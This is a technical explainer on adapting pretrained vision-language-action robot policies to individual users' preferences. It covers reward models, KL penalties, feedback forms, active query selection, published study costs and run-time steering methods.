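# Aligning pretrained visuomotor robot policies with the preferences of their users

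## Why a capable robot policy can still act against its user's wishes

A visuomotor policy is a neural network that turns camera images into robot motion. Developers train such policies on large collections of demonstrations, and the best of them can fold laundry, make espresso and follow instructions in kitchens that were not in their training data. But a policy can complete a task without doing it the way a particular user wants. Aligning a policy with its user means changing how the robot acts for that person, using only as much feedback as the person can reasonably give, without damaging the robot's other skills.

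*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a robot arm picking up a bag of chips as its motivating example. The arm learned the task by imitating many different people. Its user wants the chips intact, so the arm should hold the bag by its edges, but it often squeezes the middle. Both grasps lift the bag, so a test that counts completed grasps would not detect the problem.

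### What the policy takes in and puts out

π0.7, which the company Physical Intelligence published in April 2026, is typical of current designs. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe its inputs as up to four camera views with a few seconds of history, the positions of the robot's joints, and a prompt that includes an instruction in words. The output is an action chunk: a list of 50 future commands for the joints or the gripper. Most of the company's robots run at 50 commands a second, so one chunk covers a second of motion. The robot executes the first 15 or 25 commands, and then the policy computes a new chunk from fresh images. One execution of a task from start to finish is a rollout.

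π0.7 is a vision-language-action model (VLA) because it starts from a pretrained vision-language model and takes instructions in words. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (Yadav, Zhou et al., 2025) divides the usual VLA into a vision encoder, a language-model backbone and an "action expert" that produces the robot's commands. In π0.7, the vision-language part has about four billion parameters and the action expert has 860 million.

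The training data come largely from teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot remotely while a computer records the images and the commands. The standard training method, behavioural cloning, minimises this loss over N recorded moments:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π(a | s, T)

Here s is what the robot's sensors recorded, T is the task, a is what the human operator did next, and π is the policy with weights θ. Training raises the probability of whatever the operator did. The formula has no term for the eventual user. Suppose 80 of 100 operators squeezed the middle of the bag and 20 held the edges. A policy that fits those recordings perfectly squeezes the middle in about 80% of its rollouts, which is correct under its training objective. Tian and colleagues therefore call imitation a "proxy" for the real goal, which is whatever the person values.

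Both grasps survive inside one model because of how modern policies represent actions. A network that predicted a single best command by averaging would aim somewhere between the edge and the middle, a grasp that nobody demonstrated. Diffusion and flow-matching policies avoid this by learning a whole distribution of action chunks and drawing one sample from it. In the flow-matching version that Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, set out, training takes a demonstrated chunk A and a chunk of pure random noise ε, and blends them into (1 − τ)ε + τA, where τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all demonstration). The network learns to predict the direction from noise to demonstration, A − ε. At run time the policy starts from fresh noise and repeats one small step:

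a(τ + Δτ) = a(τ) + Δτ · v(a(τ), τ, o, l, s)

Here v is the predicted direction, o the images, l the instruction and s the robot's state. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Xiaomi Robotics, 2026) presents a policy that takes five steps of Δτ = 0.2. If a single command starts at a noise value of −0.4 and the network predicts a direction of 1.0 at every step, the command moves through −0.2, 0.0, 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.6. The steps add no randomness, so with the same images and instruction, the starting noise alone determines whether the arm goes for the middle or the edges. Diffusion policies also refine noise into a chunk, but their networks learn to estimate the remaining noise, and some of their samplers add a little fresh noise along the way.

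Other VLAs emit actions as discrete tokens, much as a language model emits words. OpenVLA, an open model of this kind, produces seven tokens per command. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the exact probability of a chunk. This simple calculation does not work for a flow-matching policy because its training optimises only an approximate bound on the likelihood, as Ai and colleagues note. Methods that compare the probabilities of two behaviours under the policy therefore need extra work with flow matching.

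### The leading policies and their data

Google DeepMind released its latest VLA on 10 November 2026, and Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Several competitors have published how much data they trained on. Generalist AI reports using more than half a million hours of physical interaction data for GEN-1. None of the pretraining data came from robots, and each result the company showed required adding only about an hour of robot data. Xiaomi used over 100,000 hours of motion that people recorded with handheld grippers, then about 10,000 hours of mixed data, most of it from its own robots. NVIDIA used first-person video of people using their hands for GR00T N1.7, and found that increasing the amount from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled average task completion. The training data for π0.7 contains demonstrations on many robots, video of people,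 web data, and recordings of earlier policies, including their failures.

Yu and colleagues built a policy by connecting a newly trained action head to a frozen backbone, a vision-language model of 552 billion parameters. With ten demonstrations per task, the policy succeeded in 87.8% of trials on LIBERO-Goal, a simulated benchmark. A two-billion-parameter backbone with fifty demonstrations per task reached 85.6%.

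Larger datasets have made robots better at finishing tasks, but they do much less to settle which way of finishing them is right for a given person. Each additional contributor adds habits of grasping, stacking and folding, and nothing in the data indicates which of those habits a particular robot's owner shares. Fast learning from demonstrations may help more. Generalist AI says its newer GEN-1.5 can learn a task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration, and a user who can show the robot the right grasp may not need to judge its attempts. But many people who could not steer a robot arm through a delicate grasp can still tell at a glance which of two grasps they prefer.

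### Three things called "preference"

Robot learning papers use the word "preference" for at least three different things, and confusing them makes results look more relevant to users than they are.

"Preference optimisation" of vision-language-action models often means only training the robot to succeed at its task. *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) trained OpenVLA on pairs of preferred and rejected actions, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from such pairs without a separate scoring model. Software labelled the pairs without asking users. It drew onto each image the paths that points in the scene were about to follow, then labelled the recorded actions that produced those paths as preferred and actions from an unrelated example in the same training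 batch as rejected. This was meant to make the policy depend more on what the camera shows, and average success on the LIBERO benchmark rose by 3.15%. The gain in competence is useful, but it doesn't show whether anyone likes how the robot moves.

In the chips example, "preference" refers to how the robot does a task it can already do. *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists typical cases: a user may want the robot to move faster, follow a different path, or leave things in a different final arrangement. Two policies with the same success rate can do the task in completely different ways.

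The remaining sense concerns which object or outcome this user means. The correct mug for "Put my mug on the shelf" differs between households, and a robot that neatly shelves somebody else's mug has still failed the task. A benchmark cannot score success on this instruction until someone specifies which mug is the user's.

The boundaries can shift with the wording of the instruction. If the instruction had been "pick up the bag without crushing the chips", a crushing grasp would be a matter of success instead of manner, and would count as failure. The distinction is still good enough to work with. From here on, aligning a policy with its user concerns manner and intended outcome, and the adapted policy must still succeed at the task.

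Users can sometimes get the behaviour they want by telling the robot what to do, and this works more often than it did a few years ago. But when a dataset always shows the same behaviour in a given scene, policies trained on it tend to ignore instructions to do anything else. Ai and colleagues tested this with a table-clearing task. In their training data, rubbish always goes into the bin and dishes into a tub, and they asked for the reverse. π0.7 did this markedly better than its predecessors. One reason is that its training prompts describe both the task and how each recorded episode went, with labels for speed, mistakes and overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers argue that without such labels, training on mixed data blends different strategies together and produces poor behaviour.

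Those labels reflect the judgement of the company's annotators, though, and its engineers choose the defaults. They always request quality 5 and set the speed to match roughly the fastest 15% of recorded episodes. Someone who wants the robot to move slowly and stay well clear of a toddler may disagree with both choices. Words also don't capture every preference. "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the gripper should take the handle, and Ai and colleagues give the look of a cleanly folded T-shirt as an example of something hard to convey in language at all. Users can express preferences like these more easily by watching the robot and reacting.

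### From judgements to numbers

To learn from a user's reactions, a training program needs a model of how they arise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns every behaviour a hidden score r and assumes that the person prefers behaviour A to behaviour B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If holding the edges scores 2 and squeezing the middle scores 1, the user picks the edges in 73% of comparisons. If holding the edges scores 4 instead, the user picks it in 95%.

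Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing. The model realistically allows for inconsistent answers, and it predicts that they are most common when two behaviours are close in value. It also assumes that one number can summarise a whole rollout. A user who likes the grasp in one video and the speed in the other cannot express both preferences with a single choice.

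Nobody observes the scores directly. A reward model is a learned function that estimates them, usually a neural network that takes a video or a sequence of states and returns a number. Its training loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and, applied to the difference in scores, gives the Bradley-Terry probability again.

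If an untrained model scores the preferred rollout 0.5 and the rejected one 0.2, the loss is 0.55. If training then moves the scores to 2 and −1, the loss falls to 0.05.

Once a reward model exists, further training can push the policy towards high scores. Left unchecked, this tends to go wrong, because the reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what the user judged, and a policy that drifts far enough will find motions that score well for bad reasons. Most methods therefore also measure how far the adapted policy π has moved from the base policy, the pretrained one it started from. The standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

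KL(π ‖ base) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / base(a))

The sum runs over the possible actions a, and the logarithm is the natural one.

If the base policy squeezes the middle 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.10 when the adapted policy does so 60% of the time and 0.83 when it does so 20% of the time.

A KL penalty subtracts some multiple of this quantity from the reward, so the policy changes only where the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. The penalty is much larger for a shift toward behaviour that the base policy rarely produces. If the base policy had held the edges in only one rollout out of a thousand, moving to 80% edges would give a KL divergence of about 5.0, six times as much as in the example above. Rho and colleagues call the set of behaviours whose probability exceeds some small threshold the policy's effective support. A user who wants a behaviour outside that set has a harder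 problem than the owner of the chips, whose robot already holds the edges some of the time.

### Why the language-model recipe does not transfer directly

Companies that build chatbots already make this kind of adjustment with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of the model's answers, a reward model learns to reproduce their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to score well with the reward model. The same three stages could work for a robot in principle, but two of their assumptions fail in practice.

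People can judge a chatbot's behaviour much more quickly than a robot's. A chatbot's answer is text that can be read as soon as the model produces it. An action chunk is a table of joint commands, and hardly anyone could tell from the numbers whether a robot handling chips will crush them. Someone has to set up the scene, run the robot, watch it, and put everything back before the next attempt. An example prompt for peeling vegetables in Ai and colleagues' paper specifies an episode of 8,000 steps. At 50 commands a second, that is 160 seconds of motion, so comparing two such rollouts takes more than five minutes at normal speed and yields a single bit of information about 16,000 commands. Tian and colleagues needed about a day to collect 200 rankings for one task. The reinforcement-learning stage then requires many more trials, either on the real robot or in a simulator that somebody must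 build.

Language-model developers cut labelling costs by using one model to judge another's answers. Tian and colleagues thought this was unlikely to work for robots, because the available robot models took incompatible inputs and no good open model could judge them all. That objection has weakened since 2024. Yu and colleagues cite studies in which GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, controlled robots directly and improved its behaviour through physical feedback. Such a model can presumably also judge a video of a grasp, but it still needs input from the user on whether the edges matter.

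The other assumption is that the reward model can identify what the person was reacting to. A camera image contains the grasp, but also the tablecloth, the shadows, the colour of the bag and the position of every other object on the table. π0.7 resizes each view to 448 by 448 pixels, or about 600,000 colour values per image. A handful of comparisons cannot rule out most of what might explain the user's choices. Suppose an image encoder, the network that condenses each picture into features, tracks 10,000 independent yes-or-no features, none of which has anything to do with the user's wishes. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing with all of the user's first ten comparisons, so about ten of them will fit the data perfectly by accident. A reward model that relies on one of these, such as whether the bag is near the window, will fit the labels it has seen and then reward the wrong thing in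 another room.

More labels would fix this, but the robot's user cannot supply them in bulk. Real features are not independent, and pretraining gives an encoder some information about which differences between images are worth representing, but not about which of them this user cares about. Tian and colleagues therefore treat finding the visual features that matter to the user as a central part of the problem. Their method, RAPL, uses the user's few comparisons to adjust the encoder itself.

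## Deciding what to change and what feedback to ask for

Before asking a user for feedback, a developer should find out how often the base policy already does what the user wants. If it never does, the user has no good attempt to point to, and the developer needs another kind of feedback and probably a lot more robot time.

### Counting what the base policy does

The check is to run the base policy repeatedly, with the objects in varied positions, and record whether the robot finished the task in each rollout and whether it did so the way the user wants. The two counts should stay separate, because failing at the task is a more basic problem than doing it in a way the user dislikes. When Rho and colleagues tried π0.5, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence, on a new arm, the policy failed every attempt to put a red cube on a plate, so they fine-tuned it on 100 demonstrations before collecting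 any preferences.

If the wanted behaviour has probability p in each rollout, the chance of seeing it at least once in n rollouts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A behaviour with 2% probability shows up at least once in 50 rollouts about 64% of the time. In the other 36% of cases, the developer would wrongly conclude that the policy never does it. A 95% chance of seeing it takes 149 rollouts. A count of zero in 50 is compatible with any true frequency up to about 6%. Counts above zero are also imprecise. Ten good rollouts out of 50 suggest a frequency of 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. All these figures assume independent rollouts. Fifty runs from the same starting position provide a lot of information about that position but little about the rest of the kitchen.

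Tian and colleagues ran a small diagnosis of this kind in their real-robot experiments. They tested base policies for picking up a cup, placing a fork and picking up a bag of chips, each in 15 random arrangements of the scene. For each arrangement, they sampled 100 motion plans, grouped them into four clusters, and had the robot carry out the most likely one, which the user graded good or bad. The base policies scored 0.2 for the cup, 0.2 for the fork and 0.4 for the chips. These scores probably understate how often the policies would choose the grasp the user wanted if they sampled freely, because a grasp with a 30% probability would never run if another had 40%.

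The 100 sampled plans give a more detailed answer, and sampling them takes computing time instead of robot time. A developer can count how many of them reach for the cup's handle before the arm moves. This works for choices the robot makes early, such as where to grasp, but not for the height from which it eventually drops the fork, which depends on everything that happens before the drop.

When a preference is a matter of degree, the spread of the rollouts is more useful than a count of how many satisfy it. In one simulated lifting task, Rho and colleagues measured how far the arm strayed from the direct path in 250 rollouts of the base policy. The average was 1.90 cm, with a standard deviation of only 0.022 cm. If a user wanted a 3 cm detour, that would be 50 standard deviations above the average, and no realistic number of rollouts would include one.

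### From the diagnosis to a route

Run-time adaptation leaves the weights fixed and changes which actions the robot carries out, for example by sampling several and choosing the best. By the same formula, at least one of ten candidates will show the desired behaviour in 89% of cases if the policy produces it 20% of the time, but in only 18% of cases if the policy produces it 2% of the time. Rare behaviours also make it harder to fine-tune on the policy's own good rollouts, because the developer has to collect more data. To get 20 good rollouts, a developer needs about 100 in total at 20% and about 1,000 at 2%.

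| What the rollouts show | Route | Feedback to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The robot often fails the task | Improve competence first | Demonstrations of the task |
| A reworded instruction produces the wanted behaviour | Keep the new wording | Words |
| The wanted behaviour appears in about 10% of rollouts or more, and the preference may change or several people share the robot | Run-time adaptation | A few comparisons, or marks of good and bad |
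| It appears that often, and one user wants it every time | Fine-tuning | Preferred and rejected rollouts |
| It appears less often or never, but the rollouts vary and some come closer than others | Iterative feedback: select, retrain, run again | Selection of the best few in each round |
| It never appears, and the rollouts are nearly identical | Fine-tuning on new examples | Demonstrations or takeovers |

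The 10% threshold is a provisional value based on the sampling arithmetic, and a developer who can sample 50 candidates per decision could set it lower. Some experimental evidence supports the split between fine-tuning and iterative feedback. Rho and colleagues started three simulated tasks from policies that already succeeded about half the time, and defined the preferred rollouts as the successful ones. Imitating those rollouts worked about as well as their more elaborate iterative method, and slightly better on two of the tasks. When they wanted behaviour that the base policy did not show, imitation barely changed what the policy did.

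The last row is based on the lifting task with the tiny spread, where iterative feedback pushed the arm into larger detours but success fell to roughly 30%. A few demonstrations of the wanted path would probably be a better use of effort in that case, if someone can give them.

### What each form of feedback carries

A pairwise comparison yields at most one bit, but it requires no skill with robots and no consistent standard of what counts as good. It works badly when the two rollouts look alike, because users forced to choose may pick at random, and their choice is still recorded as a preference. Bıyık reports in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that adding an "about the same" answer made comparisons more data-efficient and easier for users. Bıyık's group also built an interface that lets people indicate how much they prefer one option.

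Shorter clips reduce the labelling effort. *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) had an annotator compare pairs of single states from a simulated task. That suits a preference about where the robot's tip is or how well two blocks line up, but a single state cannot show whether the robot moved too fast. The learned reward also stayed close to zero in regions the base policy had never visited, since nobody had labelled anything there.

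Ranking several rollouts can give more information than choosing between two. Three rollouts have six possible orders, or up to 2.6 bits, and four have 24, or up to 4.6 bits. The usual model extends the Bradley-Terry rule to more than two options by assuming that the person picks the best of the set, then the best of what remains. Under this model, if three rollouts have hidden scores of 2, 1 and 0, the user gives the correct order about 49% of the time. Longer lists are harder to remember, and people tend to guess at the order of rollouts they don't much care about. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, limited rankings to three behaviours for this reason. After a pilot study, they also added a box where users could keep a favourite for reference.

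In a large batch, selecting the best few is a compromise between a full ranking and a yes-or-no verdict. Marking the best 16 of 40 rollouts conveys up to 36 bits, compared with 159 for ranking all 40, but requires far fewer fine distinctions. The user must still watch all 40. A fixed quota also works poorly when very few or very many rollouts are good. If only three are good, the other 13 selections will merely be the least bad. This is acceptable in iterative feedback, where the least bad rollouts still show which way the policy should change, but less so when the selected rollouts are meant to be examples of the finished behaviour.

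A user can mark a rollout as good or bad without remembering any other rollout. Each mark carries a full bit of information only if good and bad are about equally likely. When the policy does the right thing 2% of the time, a mark carries 0.14 bits on average, because nearly every mark is "bad". The user's standard can also shift during a session. After watching 30 clumsy grasps, for example, they may start to accept mediocre ones. Finer rating scales record how good or bad a rollout is, but they leave more room for this drift.

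A demonstration shows the whole motion, so it contains far more information than a verdict. Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, used demonstrations to teach two robot arms to fold clothes because people find the subtleties of a fold hard to put into words. The user, or somebody acting for the user, needs to control the robot well, because a policy trained on the demonstrations will copy the operator's hesitations along with the fold. Users can instead do the task with their own hands. In HAND, a method from Bıyık's group, software tracks the user's hand in a video, searches existing robot recordings for similar movements in similar surroundings, and fine-tunes the policy on them. People recorded these demonstrations about five times faster than teleoperated ones. The method depends on the robot recordings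 already containing something close to the wanted movement.

In a takeover, the user watches the robot work and seizes control when it goes wrong, so the new data concentrate on the situations that the policy handles badly. Moletta and colleagues collected 20 of their 60 preferred demonstrations for each folding style this way, after training a first policy on the other 40. The timing of a takeover is informative too. Bıyık describes a model of it that, in simplified form, gives the probability of a takeover as

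P(takeover) = Φ(gain − c)

Here the gain is how much better the person expects their own action to be than the robot's, c is the effort of stepping in, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a gain of 1 and an effort of 0.5, the person takes over 69% of the time. If the effort rises to 2, that drops to 16% for the same mistake. In the model, not taking over also counts as mild approval. That inference is reliable only if the estimate of c is accurate, and it fails if the person has left the room.

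Unlike all of these, language lets the user choose what to give feedback on. A user who says "slower near my wheelchair" after a single rollout has specified the feature, the direction and the situation, whereas a comparison leaves the program to work out which of many differences mattered. Bıyık reports that learning from such remarks took almost half as much time as learning from comparisons, partly because people had to watch only one rollout at a time. However, "slower" doesn't specify how much the robot should slow down.

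### What published studies spent

Papers on preference learning usually report the effort required as a number of labels. Someone planning the work will find it more useful to know how long the robot is in use, how long the user takes to judge its behavior, and how long a skilled operator needs to give demonstrations.

| Study | Feedback | Robot time | Labelling time | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
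| Tian and colleagues | 200 rankings for one real task | About a day, including labelling | Part of the same day, no separate figure | 100 demonstrations for the base policy, no duration |
| Chen and colleagues, FDPP | 1,024 pairs of states per reward model | None, simulation only | No figure | Demonstrations for the base policy, no duration |
| Moletta and colleagues | 60 preferred and 60 rejected demonstrations, averaging 24 to 29 seconds | 48 to 58 minutes of recordings, no figure for resets | None: the style of folding is the label | The same 48 to 58 minutes, plus 40 to 48 for 100 earlier demonstrations |
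| Rho and colleagues | 150 labelled rollouts to make a real arm place a cube faster | Roughly 27 to 50 minutes of motion, no figure for resets or retraining | No figure | 100 demonstrations for the base policy, no duration |

The minutes in the lower two rows are the number of recordings or rollouts multiplied by their typical length, so they are minimums. In Rho and colleagues' work, rollouts shortened from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds during training.

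None of the four reports separately how long a person spent judging. Tian and colleagues needed a day, which is 2.4 minutes per ranking if they worked eight hours, and probably much of that time went on arranging objects and running the robot. At the same pace, the 20 rankings per task that their own method uses would take 48 minutes. Assuming an annotator takes five seconds per pair, the labeling for one FDPP reward model would take about 85 minutes.

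In the cloth-folding study, the rejected demonstrations were recordings of another folding style that the researchers had made anyway. Someone with similar old recordings would need to record only the 60 preferred demonstrations for each preference, which would take 24 to 29 minutes. Testing may take longer than training. Moletta and colleagues ran their policies 1,170 times to compare the methods, which would take around eight hours if each run lasted as long as a demonstration. A single household would need some test runs, but far fewer.

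### Asking fewer and better questions

Asking a user to compare two rollouts usually reveals little about their preferences. Suppose a learning program assigns equal probability to two explanations of a user's answers, that the user wants the bag held by the edges or that the user wants the arm to move slowly. Comparing a slow edge grasp with a fast squeeze won't help distinguish them, since both predict that the user will choose the slow edge grasp. A choice between a fast edge grasp and a slow squeeze is informative because the first explanation predicts the edge grasp and the second predicts the squeeze.

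Active query selection automates this reasoning. The program keeps a probability distribution over the weights ω that describe the user's taste, and picks the question with the largest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer given ω)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and E is the average over the current distribution of ω. The gain is large when the program cannot predict the answer but the user would find it obvious. If the user in the example answers according to their real preference 90% of the time, the good question yields 0.53 bits and the useless one yields none. One answer to the good question raises the program's confidence in one of the explanations from 50% to 90%. Bıyık reports that choosing questions this way made learning ten times as data-efficient as the methods it replaced. The approach also gives a rule for when to stop asking questions.

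However, the program can only pick from the rollouts it has, and these may not include a pair that would make a good question. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates new trajectories to compare instead. It draws many possible sets of weights from its current distribution and keeps the ones that differ most from each other. For each set, it finds the trajectory that would be best if those weights matched the user's real taste. It then computes the information gain of every pair of trajectories and shows the user the pair with the highest.

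CRED also changes the scene. If every route from the restaurant to the customer runs over asphalt, comparing routes can't reveal how the user feels about asphalt. CRED therefore tries different surfaces on the map, or different object positions on the table, and keeps the scene that allows the most informative question. In tests with ten simulated users, the correlation between the learned and true rewards reached 0.979 for a tabletop task and 0.906 for a delivery task. The tabletop task needed about ten questions to pass 0.95. A baseline that built its questions around its current best estimate of the user's preferences stopped improving at around 0.6.

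Tung and colleagues then recruited 25 people on a university campus, aged 20 to 39. Each answered six queries per task, choosing between two trajectories drawn as arrows over a picture of the scene. Everyone tried CRED, the best-guess baseline, and a method that chose among random trajectories in random scenes.

| Median result | CRED | Random scenes | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true reward, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
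| Correlation with the true reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED's advantages in accuracy were all statistically significant except its tabletop advantage over random scenes. Answering six well-chosen questions takes a user little effort.

The study's problem was easier than the one a robot would face at home, for two reasons. First, the experimenters told participants to prefer that the arm stay away from electronics or that the delivery robot stay off asphalt. This gave them a true reward to compare with, but the study therefore measured how well the program recovered an instruction. Real tastes are vaguer, and people may discover them only while watching. Second, the program already knew which features could matter. The reward was a weighted sum of four or five quantities, such as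 path length and the number of points where the arm passed over electronics. A program that must find the relevant features in camera images will need more than six answers.

### When the best question annoys the user

A sequence of maximally informative questions can be unpleasant to answer. Dennler and colleagues give a geometric explanation. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the program learns most from comparing behaviours that it currently scores as equal, because the user's answer breaks the tie. As its estimate approaches the user's true preferences, the user also finds these behaviours nearly equal, and all of them mediocre. A user can therefore teach for 20 minutes without seeing a good behaviour or any sign that the robot has learned.

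An alternative is CMA-ES, a search method that samples behaviours from a normal distribution and shifts the distribution towards those the user ranks highly. The options improve visibly from round to round, but many come from near the centre of the distribution and look so similar that people struggle to rank them. Dennler and colleagues' version, CMA-ES-IG, draws many samples, divides them into as many groups as there are options to show, and presents the centre of each group. The resulting options are reasonably good and easy to tell apart.

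Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 compared three methods: CMA-ES-IG, plain CMA-ES and pure information gain. They taught a robot arm to hand over a marker, a cup or a spoon, and taught a small tabletop robot called Blossom to express happiness, sadness or anger. On a scale from 0 to 8 for how well the robot adapted to them, CMA-ES-IG scored 5.18, CMA-ES 4.69 and information gain 4.48. For ease of use, CMA-ES-IG scored 5.50, CMA-ES 4.87 and information gain 5.13, and the difference between CMA-ES-IG and information gain was not significant. When participants had to rank the methods, they ranked CMA-ES-IG clearly above the other two.

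The ratings differ by less than a point, and the participants were a small group of students. The study also couldn't show which method learned people's tastes most accurately, because their true tastes were unknown. In simulations where the true taste was known, pure information gain was more accurate with four or eight features, and CMA-ES-IG was more accurate with 16 or 32. With only a few features, a developer may therefore have to give up a little accuracy to keep the user willing to continue. This is often sensible, because a user who stops after five rankings provides less information than one who gives 20 slightly less informative ones.

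The options in this study came from libraries of 1,000 handovers and 1,500 gestures that the researchers had prepared. A user whose robot has a single base policy has no such library, and the initial diagnosis shows how varied the available options are.

### Feedback from people who cannot move easily

Many people who would benefit most from an assistive robot would also find it hardest to drive one or to click through dozens of videos. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) worked with ten adults with partial or complete paralysis. Each participant watched recordings of a mobile robot fetching items in a kitchen and used three methods, in varied order, to express preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it announced what it was doing.

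A questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and open comments in speech or text took 6 minutes 16 seconds. Comparisons between pairs of settings took about 44 seconds each, so covering all 153 pairs would have taken almost two hours. The researchers stopped the comparisons after 30 minutes, when participants had completed about 41. Participants also rated comparisons as more burdensome than comments on every part of a standard workload questionnaire.

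The comparison method was a weak baseline, however, because it went through every pair, while a method like CRED would have selected a handful. The simple questionnaire was also faster than free comments, although participants found the comments less demanding mentally and physically. When a robot has three adjustable settings with about three levels each, a form may be enough. Comments become more attractive as the list of possible preferences grows, because whoever writes the form in advance will not think of everything.

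Shankar and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to turn comments into settings. The model first sorted each comment into categories from occupational therapy, such as physical limits or feelings of safety. It then derived a default for each setting, with exceptions for particular situations, and wrote the result as a decision tree. The trees correctly represented all 42 inferred preferences, and participants mostly agreed that the settings suited them. But participants judged only written settings and recorded videos. The researchers never ran the resulting policies on a robot, so nobody has checked whether a person who asked for a medium distance was comfortable when the robot actually approached.

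### Letting a vision-language model do the labelling

A vision-language model can compare two videos of a grasp in seconds and without fatigue. As future work for FDPP, Chen and colleagues proposed that the user describe the preference once, in a sentence, and a model label all the pairs. This would help most with a method that needs 1,024 labels, especially in simulation, where rollouts are easy to run and labeling takes most of the human effort. It would save less effort on a real robot, because someone still has to run the 150 rollouts and put the cube back each time.

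Existing systems of this kind mostly measure whether the robot is completing the task. Bıyık describes ReWiND, in which a reward model estimates from video what fraction of an instruction the robot has completed. The model is trained partly on videos that run forwards and then backwards, so it learns to lower its estimate when the robot undoes some of its progress. After an hour of further practice with this reward, a real two-armed robot performed five times as well as before. But a progress reward cannot distinguish an edge grasp from a squeeze unless the instruction mentions the difference.

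Better models will not remove this limitation. If 70% of people want the robot to grasp the edges and 30% don't care about the chips and want the quickest grasp, a model that sees only the video still has to give the same label whoever owns the robot. The best label it can give is "edges", which is wrong for 30% of owners. Collecting ten times as many of its labels would only train those owners' robots more thoroughly in the wrong behaviour. The limitation does not apply to checking structure, where the right answer does not depend on the user. Shankar and colleagues planted logical faults in 360 sets of decision trees and had GPT-5.1 look for them, and it scored the sets with 97% accuracy.

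The user therefore has to give the model either a description or a few labelled examples. Tian and colleagues used examples, but without a general model. They trained a reward on 20 real rankings per task, then used it to produce 200 synthetic ones. In either case, the user should also label some pairs that the labeller has not seen, including pairs where both robots complete the task. If the labeller agrees with the user on 16 of 20 such pairs, its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Because 58% is barely better than guessing, it is worth asking the user to label another 20 pairs before training on thousands of the labeller's labels.

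## Adapting behaviour without retraining the policy for each user

If the base policy already does what the user wants in some of its rollouts, a developer can often make it do so reliably without changing its weights. Roboticists call this steering. Switching the steering off restores the original policy, so the policy keeps its other skills, and users can change their preferences without waiting for it to be retrained.

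### Choosing among several action chunks

The simplest form of steering uses the randomness of diffusion and flow-matching policies. At each decision, the policy generates several action chunks, each from a different sample of starting noise. A scoring function rates the chunks, and the robot executes the first part of the best one. The scoring function may be a handwritten formula, such as the gripper's distance from the middle of the bag, or a reward model trained on the user's comparisons.

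Selection also limits how far the robot can stray. Whatever the score, choosing the best of N samples moves the distribution of chunks away from the base policy's by a KL divergence of at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

This is 1.84 for 16 candidates and still only 4.08 for 160. The score therefore has limited influence on each decision, which limits the damage a badly designed score can do but also the benefit of a good one.

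A chunk covers only a second or so of motion, which makes some preferences hard to score. The program has to rate a grasp before the bag has left the table, and the chunk may not show where the bag will end up. Successive choices can also conflict. If one chunk heads for the left edge and the next for the right, the arm moves back and forth between them, so a developer may need to add a penalty for abandoning the previous plan.

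### Bending a chunk with a gradient

Guidance changes the chunks themselves. It needs a cost c that falls as the motion gets closer to what the user wants, and it alternates between the policy's own refinement and a small correction:

1. The policy carries out one denoising step on the chunk x.
2. The program converts x into the path that the gripper would follow, and computes the cost of that path.
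3. It computes the gradient ∇c(x), the direction in which small changes to x raise the cost fastest.
4. It moves x a short way in the opposite direction, x ← x − η∇c(x), where η is the step size, and returns to the first step.

In the earlier flow-matching example, a command moved from −0.4 to 0.6 in five steps. If guidance added 0.05 after each step and the network's predictions stayed the same, the command would end at 0.85. In practice the predictions change, because the network pulls the chunk back towards motions it learned in training. Jia and How noticed this with a delivery robot and applied all their corrections after the last denoising step instead (*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, 2026). But the network then cannot repair a motion that the gradient has made unnatural.

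The conversion in step 2 is easy to get wrong. When Jia and How steered π0, an early VLA from Physical Intelligence, they found that the gripper should have been 315 mm away at the end of a chunk according to the sum of its commands. In their simulator it was only 98 mm away, because the controller carried out only a fraction of each command. Guidance based on the longer path would have optimised a motion the robot never made. Fitting one correction factor per axis reduced the typical error to 19 mm.

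### Learning which noise to start from

A developer can also steer the policy by controlling its starting noise, provided that the denoising steps add no randomness. DSRL (diffusion steering via reinforcement learning) trains a small network to choose this noise. The network takes the robot's observations s and proposes a noise value w. The frozen base policy F uses both to produce a chunk, a = F(s, w). The robot executes the chunk, and a reward measures how good the result was. Reinforcement learning then makes the network more likely to propose noise values that led to high rewards. In the chips example, the network would learn to choose from the one-fifth of noise values that produce an edge grasp.

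The learning algorithm treats the base policy as part of the robot, so the developer needs to be able to set the policy's noise but does not need access to its weights. This could matter if a company sells a policy without releasing the weights.

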